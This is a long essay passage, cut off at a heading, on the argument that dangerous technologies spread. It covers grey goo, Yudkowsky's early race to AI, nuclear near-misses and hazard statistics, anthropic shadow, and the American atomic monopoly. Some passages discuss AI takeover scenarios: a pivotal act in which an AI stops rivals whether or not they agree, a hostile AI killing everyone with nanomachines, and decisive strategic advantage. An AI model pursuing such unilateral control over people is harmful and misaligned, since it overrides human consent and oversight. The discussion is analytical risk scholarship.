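Most of the debate goes back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a machine called an assembler, a programmable arm small enough to hold a reactive molecule in place until it bonds to a growing structure. Cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which joins amino acids into a protein in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Drexler took this as proof that programmable molecular machines are possible, and expected engineers to build the first crude assemblers out of proteins.

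A single assembler would be almost useless, because at a million atoms a second it would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram of diamond. Assemblers would therefore have to copy themselves first. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours.

"Grey goo" is the name for what might follow if such machines escaped and fed on living things. Drexler warned that they could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". But he thought careful builders could avoid this fairly easily, for example by leaving out the gene shuffling that helps living things evolve. He worried more about theft and abuse, because the builders would then face intelligent opponents.

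### The leading force

Drexler called whoever was ahead in the technology the "leading force", and hoped it would be an alliance of democracies. It would start by giving everyone the benefits in a safe form. "Limited assemblers" would make only what they were programmed to make and could copy themselves only a fixed number of times, or not at all. Inventors could experiment in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a workspace no wider than a human hair and a charge that would incinerate the contents if anyone broke in. The leading force could also destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers.

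These steps would only buy time. Drexler thought nothing short of totalitarian policing could stop other groups indefinitely, and such policing would be about as dangerous as the machines. The leading force would use the time to build "active shields", automated defenses that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Inventors would pit shields against attackers inside the sealed laboratories, and engineers would test the best shields in space. If automated systems could do engineering a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would allow as much work on shields as people could do in a million years.

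The plan resembles Yudkowsky's pivotal act until it comes to rivals.

| Step | Drexler's leading force | Yudkowsky's pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive first | Democracies build assemblers before hostile states do. | One laboratory builds safe AGI before others build dangerous AGI. |
| Stay safe | Builders limit copying and test designs in sealed laboratories. | Builders solve alignment, with no second try. |
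| Deal with rivals | Democracies keep their lead but do not threaten other governments' control of their own territory. | The AI stops rivals whether or not they agree. |
| End the danger | Shields destroy dangerous machines that someone has already built. | Nobody can build a dangerous machine. |

Drexler accepted versions of the scale, spread and delay premises, and applied the last two to AI as well as nanotechnology. He rejected the defense premise, pointing out that cells and immune systems have held off viruses and bacteria through a billion-year arms race. This is only partly reassuring, because immune systems have preserved life as a whole but many individuals have died of infections, and a shield against grey goo must never fail completely.

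He also considered stopping everyone else by force, but rejected the idea. Inspectors could not find microscopic machines or secret software, so one power would have to conquer and occupy nuclear-armed rivals. It would then have to give up the technology itself and watch the whole world forever. If its vigilance ever lapsed, the threat would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been free to work on shields against it.

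The book is not entirely consistent about this. In the chapter on shields, Drexler expects that a leading force unsure of winning an arms race would use its strength to stop any opponent from catching up. The shields would then face only attackers who had gathered their resources in secret. His confidence in defense therefore depends partly on something close to the forcible stop that he rejects in the next chapter.

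### Relinquishment and preemption

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics might let small groups cause mass destruction with little more than knowledge. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies, including nanotechnology, and the research that leads to them. He rejected active shields because a shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He cited the renunciation of biological weapons as one precedent, but it is a poor example because the Soviet Union had a secret program.

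The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He considered the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight to bans. Drexler had made a similar objection in 1986, arguing that biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or economic benefits, so there is no natural place to stop.

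*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) came closest to the proliferation argument. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler. In his scenario, dangerous replicators are much easier to make than a defense against them, designs for them may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. He concludes that sooner or later somebody would release a replicator that destroyed the biosphere, and that the only option is to keep assemblers from spreading until reliable defenses are in place.

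In Bostrom's scenario, most countries accept temporary limits on the use of assemblers, along with thorough monitoring. They pressure any state that refuses, and if persuasion fails, they use or threaten force. Bostrom would treat a decision to develop the technology without enough regulation as an act of aggression, since it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. But he thinks the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to ordinary people in the country they attacked.

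This policy is much more restrained than a pivotal act, because states rather than a laboratory carry it out, they try persuasion first, and the restrictions end when defenses are ready. It also depends on the defense premise being true only for a while. The weak point is the list of things the attackers are supposed to know. In a real crisis, governments would probably disagree about how hard the defense was to build and how close the other laboratories were.

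Threats could also make cooperation harder. In an essay on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that Drexler cofounded, Mark Gubrud argues that arms control and collective security might keep the peace among countries with assemblers. But he thinks they would probably collapse if nations kept threatening one another with force.

### How fast could grey goo spread?

Physical limits make the worst scenarios less plausible. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly self-copying machines could consume the biosphere. If heat and distance were no obstacle, a single machine that copied itself every 100 seconds would have enough descendants after about two hours to consume it.

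Machines drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth, but machines released at a million evenly spaced sites would need only 40 minutes because they would have less far to travel. An attacker might arrange such a release, but an accident would probably start in one place.

Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, so converting the Earth's 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. If the planet were 4°C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10^16 more watts into space. Dividing the heat by that rate gives the shortest time in which the machines could finish without warming the Earth further:

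5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months

Freitas chose 4°C because he thought people would notice that much warming immediately. Faster machines would run hotter and give themselves away sooner.

Freitas's result depends on his assumption about heat. Drexler thought that assemblers might in theory waste only a thousandth as much energy, in which case the same calculation would give about 14 hours, but Freitas knew of no design that could come close. Freitas also expected defenders to need, besides detection, nanotechnology about as advanced as the attacker's. This supports Drexler's plan over Joy's, because people who had given up nanotechnology might see the goo coming and be unable to stop it.

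### Could anyone build an assembler?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site, and there would not be enough room for that many arms. The arms would also be made of atoms, which would tend to stick to whatever they were holding. Smalley called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

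Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes hold molecules in the right position to react by ordinary chemistry, and he expected assemblers to do the same. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would not need enzymes or water.

The exchange did not settle the question. Ribosomes show that some molecular machines can follow a program, but not that one could build nearly anything. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general assembler, which suggests that building one is at least much harder than he and his readers expected. Progress in what people now call nanotechnology is weak evidence either way. Open Philanthropy points out that the term covers things like carbon nanotubes, which don't involve programmable manufacturing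 of large objects.

Even if assemblers are possible, manufacturers may have no reason to make anything like grey goo. Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that useful molecular manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold its molecular tools in fixed positions and take its power, materials and instructions from outside. It could make parts for another factory, but it could not move around and consume living things. A machine that had to gather its own materials and energy would be more complicated and less efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the fear of runaway replicators had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition.

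By then Drexler regarded weapons as a more serious danger than grey goo. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* similarly concludes that someone would have to design grey goo deliberately, if it is possible at all, but that the technology could make new weapons quick and cheap to produce. This weakens the spread premise, because if well-meaning manufacturers cannot cause the catastrophe by accident, only those who would build such weapons can cause it.

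### Racing to build AI first

Yudkowsky originally wanted to build AI quickly to prevent a nanotechnology disaster. In late 1998 he told a mailing list that his reason was "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists", in a message that Brown, another member, quoted and answered. Yudkowsky expected grey goo within a few years. He saw no point in slowing nanotechnology down, because that would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of the American company Zyvex.

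Brown had never found grey goo plausible. Brown argued that even a fairly specialized assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. This point has held up well so far. Brown also thought that people would be safer with many roughly equal powers restraining one another than with a single all-powerful being.

In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance of survival and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, according to messages quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum post. On January 1, 2000, he published a strategy, *The Plan to Singularity*, in which he wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology" (Yudkowsky 2000). He aimed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. The goal was to create at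 least one superhuman mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe", which is close to what he later called a pivotal act.

The plan called for a nonprofit to do the work. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on July 27, 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The plan is better evidence of Yudkowsky's reasons than of the institute's official policy, because he wrote it before the institute existed and later added a note calling much of it obsolete. But that note is mostly about how to build the AI, and he did not withdraw the warning about nanotechnology in it. The institute's announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives its long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly. Yudkowsky used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence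 greater than any human's.

His views on regulation have reversed since 2000, when he wanted supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade any rules that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He now wants states to enforce a moratorium on AI, with airstrikes if necessary. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's present name, says the institute set out to accelerate AI but has concentrated on the risks since 2005.

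He hardly changed his belief that dangerous technology spreads and that restraint only delays it, but he did change his opinion of AI. In 1998 he wrote that he would trust an AI over any human. He later concluded that an AI would kill everyone unless its builders solved alignment first. By that standard, the institute would probably have caused the extinction it was trying to prevent if it had succeeded by 2010.

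In 2002, Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, though he listed a badly programmed one among the ways humanity could die out. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of AI at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the period in which nanotechnology was dangerous. Suppose each technology has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, but AI removes the danger from nanotechnology if AI comes first. Humanity then survives 80 percent of the time with AI first and 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) with nanotechnology first. But if hurrying raises the danger from AI to 40 percent, survival with AI first falls to 60 percent and the better choice is to wait. And if nanotechnology isn't coming at all, hurrying increases the danger from AI without reducing any danger from nanotechnology.

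The satirical post uses this history to make its own proves-too-much objection. It multiplies a tiny chance of stopping grey goo by an enormous number of future lives and concludes that donors should spend $3 quadrillion on AI. This is a fair joke about expected value, but Yudkowsky made a different mistake. He thought disaster was likely, and he was too confident about when it would come and what would prevent it.

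### What people could have known in 1990

Suppose an American official had read *Engines of Creation* in 1990 and decided to stop nanotechnology by force. There was no assembler project to attack. The official would have had to close biochemistry and computer laboratories around the world, including in the Soviet Union, to prevent a machine that nobody knew how to build. The attempt would have been a mistake by the standards of the time, and Drexler had already published most of the reasons.

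However, the proliferation argument would not have required such an attack, because it applies only to the first holder of the technology, and no one had an assembler. Nanotechnology is therefore a better warning against using force before anyone has the technology, as a military moratorium would, than against a pivotal act.

Because nobody has built an assembler, the other premises are also untested. People could see how fast nuclear technology and encryption spread and how much harm they did, but nobody knows whether a working assembler would have stayed in a few laboratories or whether active shields would have worked. The fact that grey goo never happened shows that the forecasts were wrong about timing, and perhaps about feasibility, but it doesn't show that a world full of assemblers would have been safe.

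AGI could also be much further away than its developers expect, but the evidence for it is already far better than it ever was for assemblers. Nobody in 1990 could point to weak assemblers that improved every year, whereas AI companies now release stronger models every few months.

The technical dispute still matters for AGI because Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario relies on self-replicating nanomachines. If Smalley was right, a hostile AI would need another weapon, such as an engineered pathogen. Freitas's limits are less reassuring, because the machines would not have to eat the biosphere to kill everyone. If a microgram per person were enough, killing eight billion people would take 8 kilograms of nanomachines. By Freitas's figure, making that much would release about as much heat as burning 25 liters of gasoline, which nobody would notice.

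## Catastrophe avoided or catastrophe postponed

Grey goo has not destroyed the biosphere, and nuclear weapons have not ended civilization. Critics of the proliferation argument can cite both as predicted disasters that did not happen, but its defenders can reply that they may not have happened yet. Bostrom takes this view of technology in general. He writes that people have so far avoided inventing anything that destroys civilization by default, but not through care or wisdom: "We have just been lucky." If so, the critics' examples prove little. The delay premise also looks stronger, because decades of treaties and restraint may only have delayed the catastrophe.

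We cannot tell why a technology has gone decades without a catastrophe just by counting disasters. The danger may never have existed, as with the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. People may have removed the danger, as when industry gave up the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or the danger may remain, but nothing has set it off.

### What 81 quiet years show

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Let h be the annual hazard, the chance that a nuclear war starts in a given year if none has started already. If h is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war is

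(1 − h)^81

That chance is about 92 percent if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, 44 percent if it is 1 percent, 8 percent if it is 3 percent, and 5 percent if it is about 3.6 percent. A constant hazard above 3.6 percent would produce such a long quiet period less than one time in twenty, so the record rules it out at 95 percent confidence. Starting the count in 1949, when a second country got the bomb, raises that limit only to 3.8 percent.

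This is not very reassuring, since a hazard of 3.6 percent a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not within 19 years. But the record is still some evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought it equally likely that the hazard was zero or 1 percent a year. After 81 years without a nuclear war, they should lower the probability of the 1 percent hazard from 50 percent to about 31 percent. If the alternative to zero had been 3 percent a year, its probability would have fallen to about 8 percent.

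Neither assumption behind the formula is quite true. The hazard was surely higher during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than in most other years, and the crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct communications link, so events in one year changed the risk in later ones. The limit on the average hazard still roughly holds, because a long period without war is evidence against a high total risk, however unevenly that risk was spread. If the chance of war was 10 percent in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other 80 years, the chance of no war over the whole period was 83 percent. But if the hazard varies, its past average may be a poor guide to next year's hazard.

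The forum post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues that this part of the nuclear hazard has fallen. A reader replied that early-warning systems have probably become more reliable, but that China's adoption of launch on warning, the policy of firing before incoming missiles land, could raise the risk of an accident by half or more. The number of years without a nuclear war cannot settle this disagreement.

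### How close the near misses came

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defense command, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified records. American missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Six minutes later, after satellites had failed to confirm any missiles, leaders decided not to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training exercise tape into the live system.

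There was another false warning the next year. Kimball (2019) recounts that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned in a 3 a.m. telephone call on June 3, 1980, that NORAD's computers were reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. Three days later the computers produced almost the same warning, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The defense secretary told President Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

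In another case, one person's judgment stopped a false warning. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, could signal an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. Soviet authorities arrested him in October 1962, and the calls came in November. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reports that Gervase Cowell, who ran the British intelligence station in Moscow, decided not to pass the warning on.

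Historians disagree about what such incidents show. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Pelopidas concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed dozens of alleged crises and technical failures and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and the incidents did not come very close to war. The 1979 alarm fits either reading, since the warning system failed but the check against satellite data worked.

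The dispute is about how likely each incident was to end in war. Suppose there were 40 incidents. If each had a 1 percent chance of causing a war, the average hazard was about 0.5 percent a year and the chance of avoiding war in all 40 was 67 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, the average hazard was about 2.5 percent a year and the chance of avoiding war was 13 percent. The absence of war is therefore some evidence for Tertrais's view, but it cannot show whether a typical incident had a 1 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of ending in war.

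### What experts and forecasters estimate

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts. In it, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. They completed two surveys a month apart, and the median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median expert gave 5 percent, the median superforecaster 1 percent, and the median member of the American public 10 percent.

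Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. In this table, the yearly rates for 2024 and everything in the last column come from the formula for quiet years.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Median forecast | Yearly rate | Chance of 81 quiet years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% | 58% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% | 16% |
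| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% | 91% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% | 96% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | about 0.25% | 82% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | about 0.05% | 96% |

The rates differ partly because they cover different events, and a single explosion is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. All of them are below 3.6 percent, so the absence of such events so far does not rule any of the rates out. The research group Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters, and estimated the annual risk at about 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia.

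In 2026 the physicist David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at about 2 percent a year, up from 1 percent, and concluded that "the half-life of humanity is currently around 35 years", according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. His arithmetic is right, because at 2 percent a year there is an even chance of a nuclear war within about 34 years. But that would be the half-life of humanity only if every nuclear war killed everyone.

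A more serious problem with all of these figures is that people learn to estimate probabilities well by comparing their forecasts with what happens, and nuclear war offers almost no cases for comparison. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts considered imaginary crises, each of which had already killed 25 people. They estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate through five further stages, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear strike on an American state. In one scenario involving China, estimates for the last stage ranged from about 9 percent to less than one in 10^20. The participants' fields of expertise did not explain their disagreements.

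Modest differences in the probability assigned to each step can produce very large differences in the final estimate. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 percent chance puts the risk of reaching the last step at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step a 1 percent chance puts it at one in 10 billion.

Opinions also change quickly. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of strategists in the Atlantic Council's yearly survey who expected no nuclear use in the next ten years rose from 52 percent to 78 percent in a single year. The real danger probably did not change that much. Most of this evidence is consistent with a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of a large nuclear war each year, but a more precise estimate would not deserve much trust.

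### Whether survivors underestimate the danger

A quiet record might also mislead people because nobody would be left to record the worst disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates of such risks based on history will therefore be too low.

Ćirković and colleagues imagine a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years and leaves humans a 10 percent chance of survival. Out of 200 planets like the Earth, 100 would have no eruption. The other 100 would have one, and people would survive on ten of them. Of the 110 planets that still had people, only ten, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took that as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the error, and for an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues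 say that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. If eruptions were as frequent and deadly as in the example, people would be very unlikely to survive for many periods, so long survival is evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that this evidence exactly cancels the bias, and that the observed frequency is a good guide to the true frequency when the record is long enough.

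Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which they survived. If the true rate is one half per period, the chance of that history is

11 × 0.5 × 0.5^10 × 0.1

or about 1 in 1,900. If the true rate is 1 in 11, the chance is about 1 in 26. The evidence favors the lower rate by a factor of about 72, even though nobody could have observed a fatal eruption.

Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence about their diet, because the researcher would have found living centenarians whatever they ate. But if the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence that their diet was healthy. To show that humanity is more like the second group, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history. She would still exist if an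 eruption had killed everyone here, so her evidence has no survivorship bias. She would conclude from our long survival that fatal eruptions are rare, and we have the same evidence as she does.

The argument depends on Thomas's assumption that we should match our expectations to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many people exist. Some philosophers who work on such puzzles disagree. If Thomas is right, the Earth's survival was legitimate evidence that particle accelerators are safe, and Tegmark and Bostrom were wrong to object to using it.

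The dispute matters little for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. If there is a 90 percent chance that observers survive, the error in Ćirković and colleagues' formula is at most about 11 percent. They write mainly about natural disasters and say that deep history provides little evidence about man-made ones. It provides none about AGI, because nobody has built one and there are not yet any catastrophe-free years to count.

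### Which technologies are still dangerous

The reply that disaster has not happened yet is strong in the case of nuclear weapons. The warheads and missiles exist, false alarms have occurred, and no country can block a large attack. Fear of retaliation and better communications may have lowered the risk, but they have not eliminated the weapons.

Engineered pathogens are also a continuing danger. Viruses have escaped from laboratories, possibly including one in Wuhan. Even the lower published estimates of accident risk make a pandemic plausible over several decades of research. Bostrom worries more about a discovery that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. In that case, we could infer almost nothing about the hazard from past years, because so few people had the capability. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies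 could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would need their own synthesis machines.

Recombinant DNA shows why each danger of a technology needs to be assessed separately. The original fear about tumor viruses was largely mistaken, but someone could still use the same techniques to make a germ deadlier.

The reply is weak for power reactors, because the predicted accidents have already happened. Chernobyl and Fukushima did great damage but did not threaten civilization. Reactors could still contribute to a catastrophe by helping a country build bombs, but that is part of the risk from nuclear weapons.

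The reply that catastrophe has only been postponed hardly applies to strong cryptography, because even the officials who feared it warned only of crime and terrorism, not the end of civilization.

### When "not yet" becomes an excuse

Anyone whose prediction of disaster has failed can say that the disaster is still coming. Someone who predicted grey goo by 2015 could move the date to 2050 and later to 2100. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, makes a similar complaint about nuclear alarmism. He points to many crises in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, and suggests that the last real danger of thermonuclear war came during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

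A warning of catastrophe should include a hazard estimate that experience could lower. If someone in 1945 had put the hazard of nuclear war at 10 percent a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 1 in 5,000, so either the estimate was too high or the hazard soon fell. An estimate of 1 percent a year is still consistent with the record, though anyone who made it should now be somewhat less confident in it. If someone gives no estimate, or raises their estimate of the future hazard each time a forecast fails, no number of years without a catastrophe could count against their claim.

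This test takes a long time when the hazard is low. It would take 299 years without a catastrophe to rule out a constant annual hazard of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, and almost 3,000 years to rule out 0.1 percent. Defenders of such estimates should therefore say what else would change their minds, such as fewer false alarms, smaller arsenals or a working defense. For AGI, they would have to name results from weaker systems that would lower their estimate, because they cannot wait for a long record of safe operation.

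### What delay is worth

Even if a danger persists, restraint may do more than postpone the catastrophe. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year makes a catastrophe practically certain eventually. But if the hazard starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 82 percent. The delay premise is therefore true if the hazard stays constant, but probably false if it falls at this rate.

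There are known ways to lower the risk from nuclear weapons. In a survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. One is a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the experts thought would cut the risk by a quarter. But they saw only a 15 percent chance that governments would build it. Bostrom allows that some technologies may have no affordable protection against them, in which case the world stays vulnerable for as long as it has them.

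The value of a delay also depends on what comes after it. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) criticizes estimates that confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all time, or that ignore other dangers. If humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction every year forever, it can expect to last about a century, and eliminating the risk for one year adds only about one year. The gain is much larger if people use the safe year to lower the risk in every later year.

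Yudkowsky says that shared restraint only extends a time limit, but he thinks safe superintelligence is possible. In the same list he writes that people could probably build one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that really work. If so, people lack the necessary knowledge, and delay gives researchers a chance to acquire some of it. He would answer that they would still get only one try, so whether delay helps enough depends on how much they can learn from weaker systems.

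Whether a pause avoids catastrophe or only postpones it also depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. Suppose that one laboratory could build AGI today, with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a 20-year pause would give researchers time to cut that chance to 25 percent. If only one laboratory could still build AGI after the pause, the pause would have halved the risk. But if cheaper chips and better algorithms had enabled five laboratories to build it, and each went ahead independently, the risk would be 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76 percent. A pause would then have to slow the spread of chips and algorithms as well as give safety researchers more time.

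## The power to stop everyone else

A pause that lets five laboratories catch up can be more dangerous than no pause. The proliferation argument's remedy is for the first holder of safe AGI to stop the other four. This relies on the power premise, that the first holder is able to stop everyone else. That premise was plainly false for most earlier technologies, but it was much more plausible for the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had it.

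### What the power has to accomplish

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an online reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters, he defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder could use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

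Stopping rival AI projects might take less than complete domination, but it makes three separate demands on whoever attempts it:

- Stop every rival, including secret projects and those that nuclear-armed states protect.
- Keep them stopped, even as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.
- Do both at a cost below that of the danger.

An actor that can threaten others with destruction may still be unable to dominate them. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be a much higher bar, because the actor may also have to be safe from future attacks.

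The third demand is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, D the deaths it would cause, s the share of the risk that force would remove, and C the expected deaths from using force. Force costs less than the danger only if

p × s × D > C

Supporters of a forcible stop usually argue about p and D, but a small s can defeat their case even when both are large.

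### The American monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The size of the early American stockpile was secret for decades. According to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the first official figures in 1993. They appear in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers.

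| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Combined yield in megatons, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Both series show that the American nuclear monopoly was weak for most of the time it lasted. The entire official stockpile of 1948 had about a twelfth of the explosive power of the Castle Bravo bomb tested in 1954. Even these counts may overstate the arsenal, because in April 1947 the United States probably had parts for only seven bombs and had not fully assembled any.

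American officials knew the atomic monopoly would end, and they took the danger to civilization seriously. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a government study of how to control atomic energy, said that the monopoly "could not be permanent", though experts disagreed about how long other nations would need to catch up. In September 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, urged President Truman to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* described a bargain that might save civilization "not for five or for twenty years, but forever". He warned that if the Soviets distrusted American motives, they would work harder on their own bomb and an agreement would become much less likely.

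Some officials considered restraint. In late 1945 Groves and Bush, who had led the bomb project and the wartime science effort, suggested voluntarily ensuring that some bomb material could not be used in weapons without a period of preparation, to remove the threat of sudden attack. In October 1946 the physicist Richard Tolman wrote a classified analysis of whether to stop making bombs altogether. He worried that a highly publicized halt followed by a restart would damage international relations. *Weekly Document 14: Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (2012) concludes that halting production was still thinkable in 1946 but became unthinkable within a few years.

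### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, based largely on the Acheson-Lilienthal study. An international agency would take control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were operating. The permanent members of the Security Council would also give up their veto on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment for breaking the rules.

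Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, explains that the plan collapsed because Stalin saw that the United States and its allies could easily outvote him. The Soviet Union proposed that the Americans destroy their bombs first. Neither side would disarm or open its laboratories before the other did. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin already had a bomb project and did not want foreign inspectors.

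Anyone in 1946 who believed the delay premise had strong evidence for it. The leading power had offered an agreement, but its main rival had refused and was building the weapon.

### Threatening or attacking the Soviet Union

Bertrand Russell drew roughly that conclusion. According to The Spectator (1996), he suggested in 1946 that the West threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs while the Soviets had none, and use the bombs if the Soviets then tried to impose communism on the West by military force. In other statements from those years, he wanted to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons.

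His later accounts conflicted. In 1953 he denied ever advocating such a policy. In a letter he published in May 1959, which The Spectator (1970) reprinted, he said he had believed the denial when he wrote it because he had completely forgotten his earlier view. Also in 1959, a BBC interviewer asked him whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

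Scholars still disagree about whether that answer was fair to himself. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell wanted a conditional threat that would prevent a war, and that his later misstatements made him look as if he had something to hide. Perkins agrees that Russell apparently expected the policy to work without fighting. His expectation matters more for judging his motives than for judging the policy. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and if Stalin had refused, the West would have had to start the war or admit that it was bluffing.

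The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was blunter. In a remark that *Life* magazine printed after his death in 1957, he asked why people who were ready to bomb the Russians tomorrow should not do it today. But he did not think force or prohibition could make technology in general safe. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* he wrote that "for progress there is no cure", and that the only possible safety was relative and came from day-to-day judgment.

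### Why Washington declined

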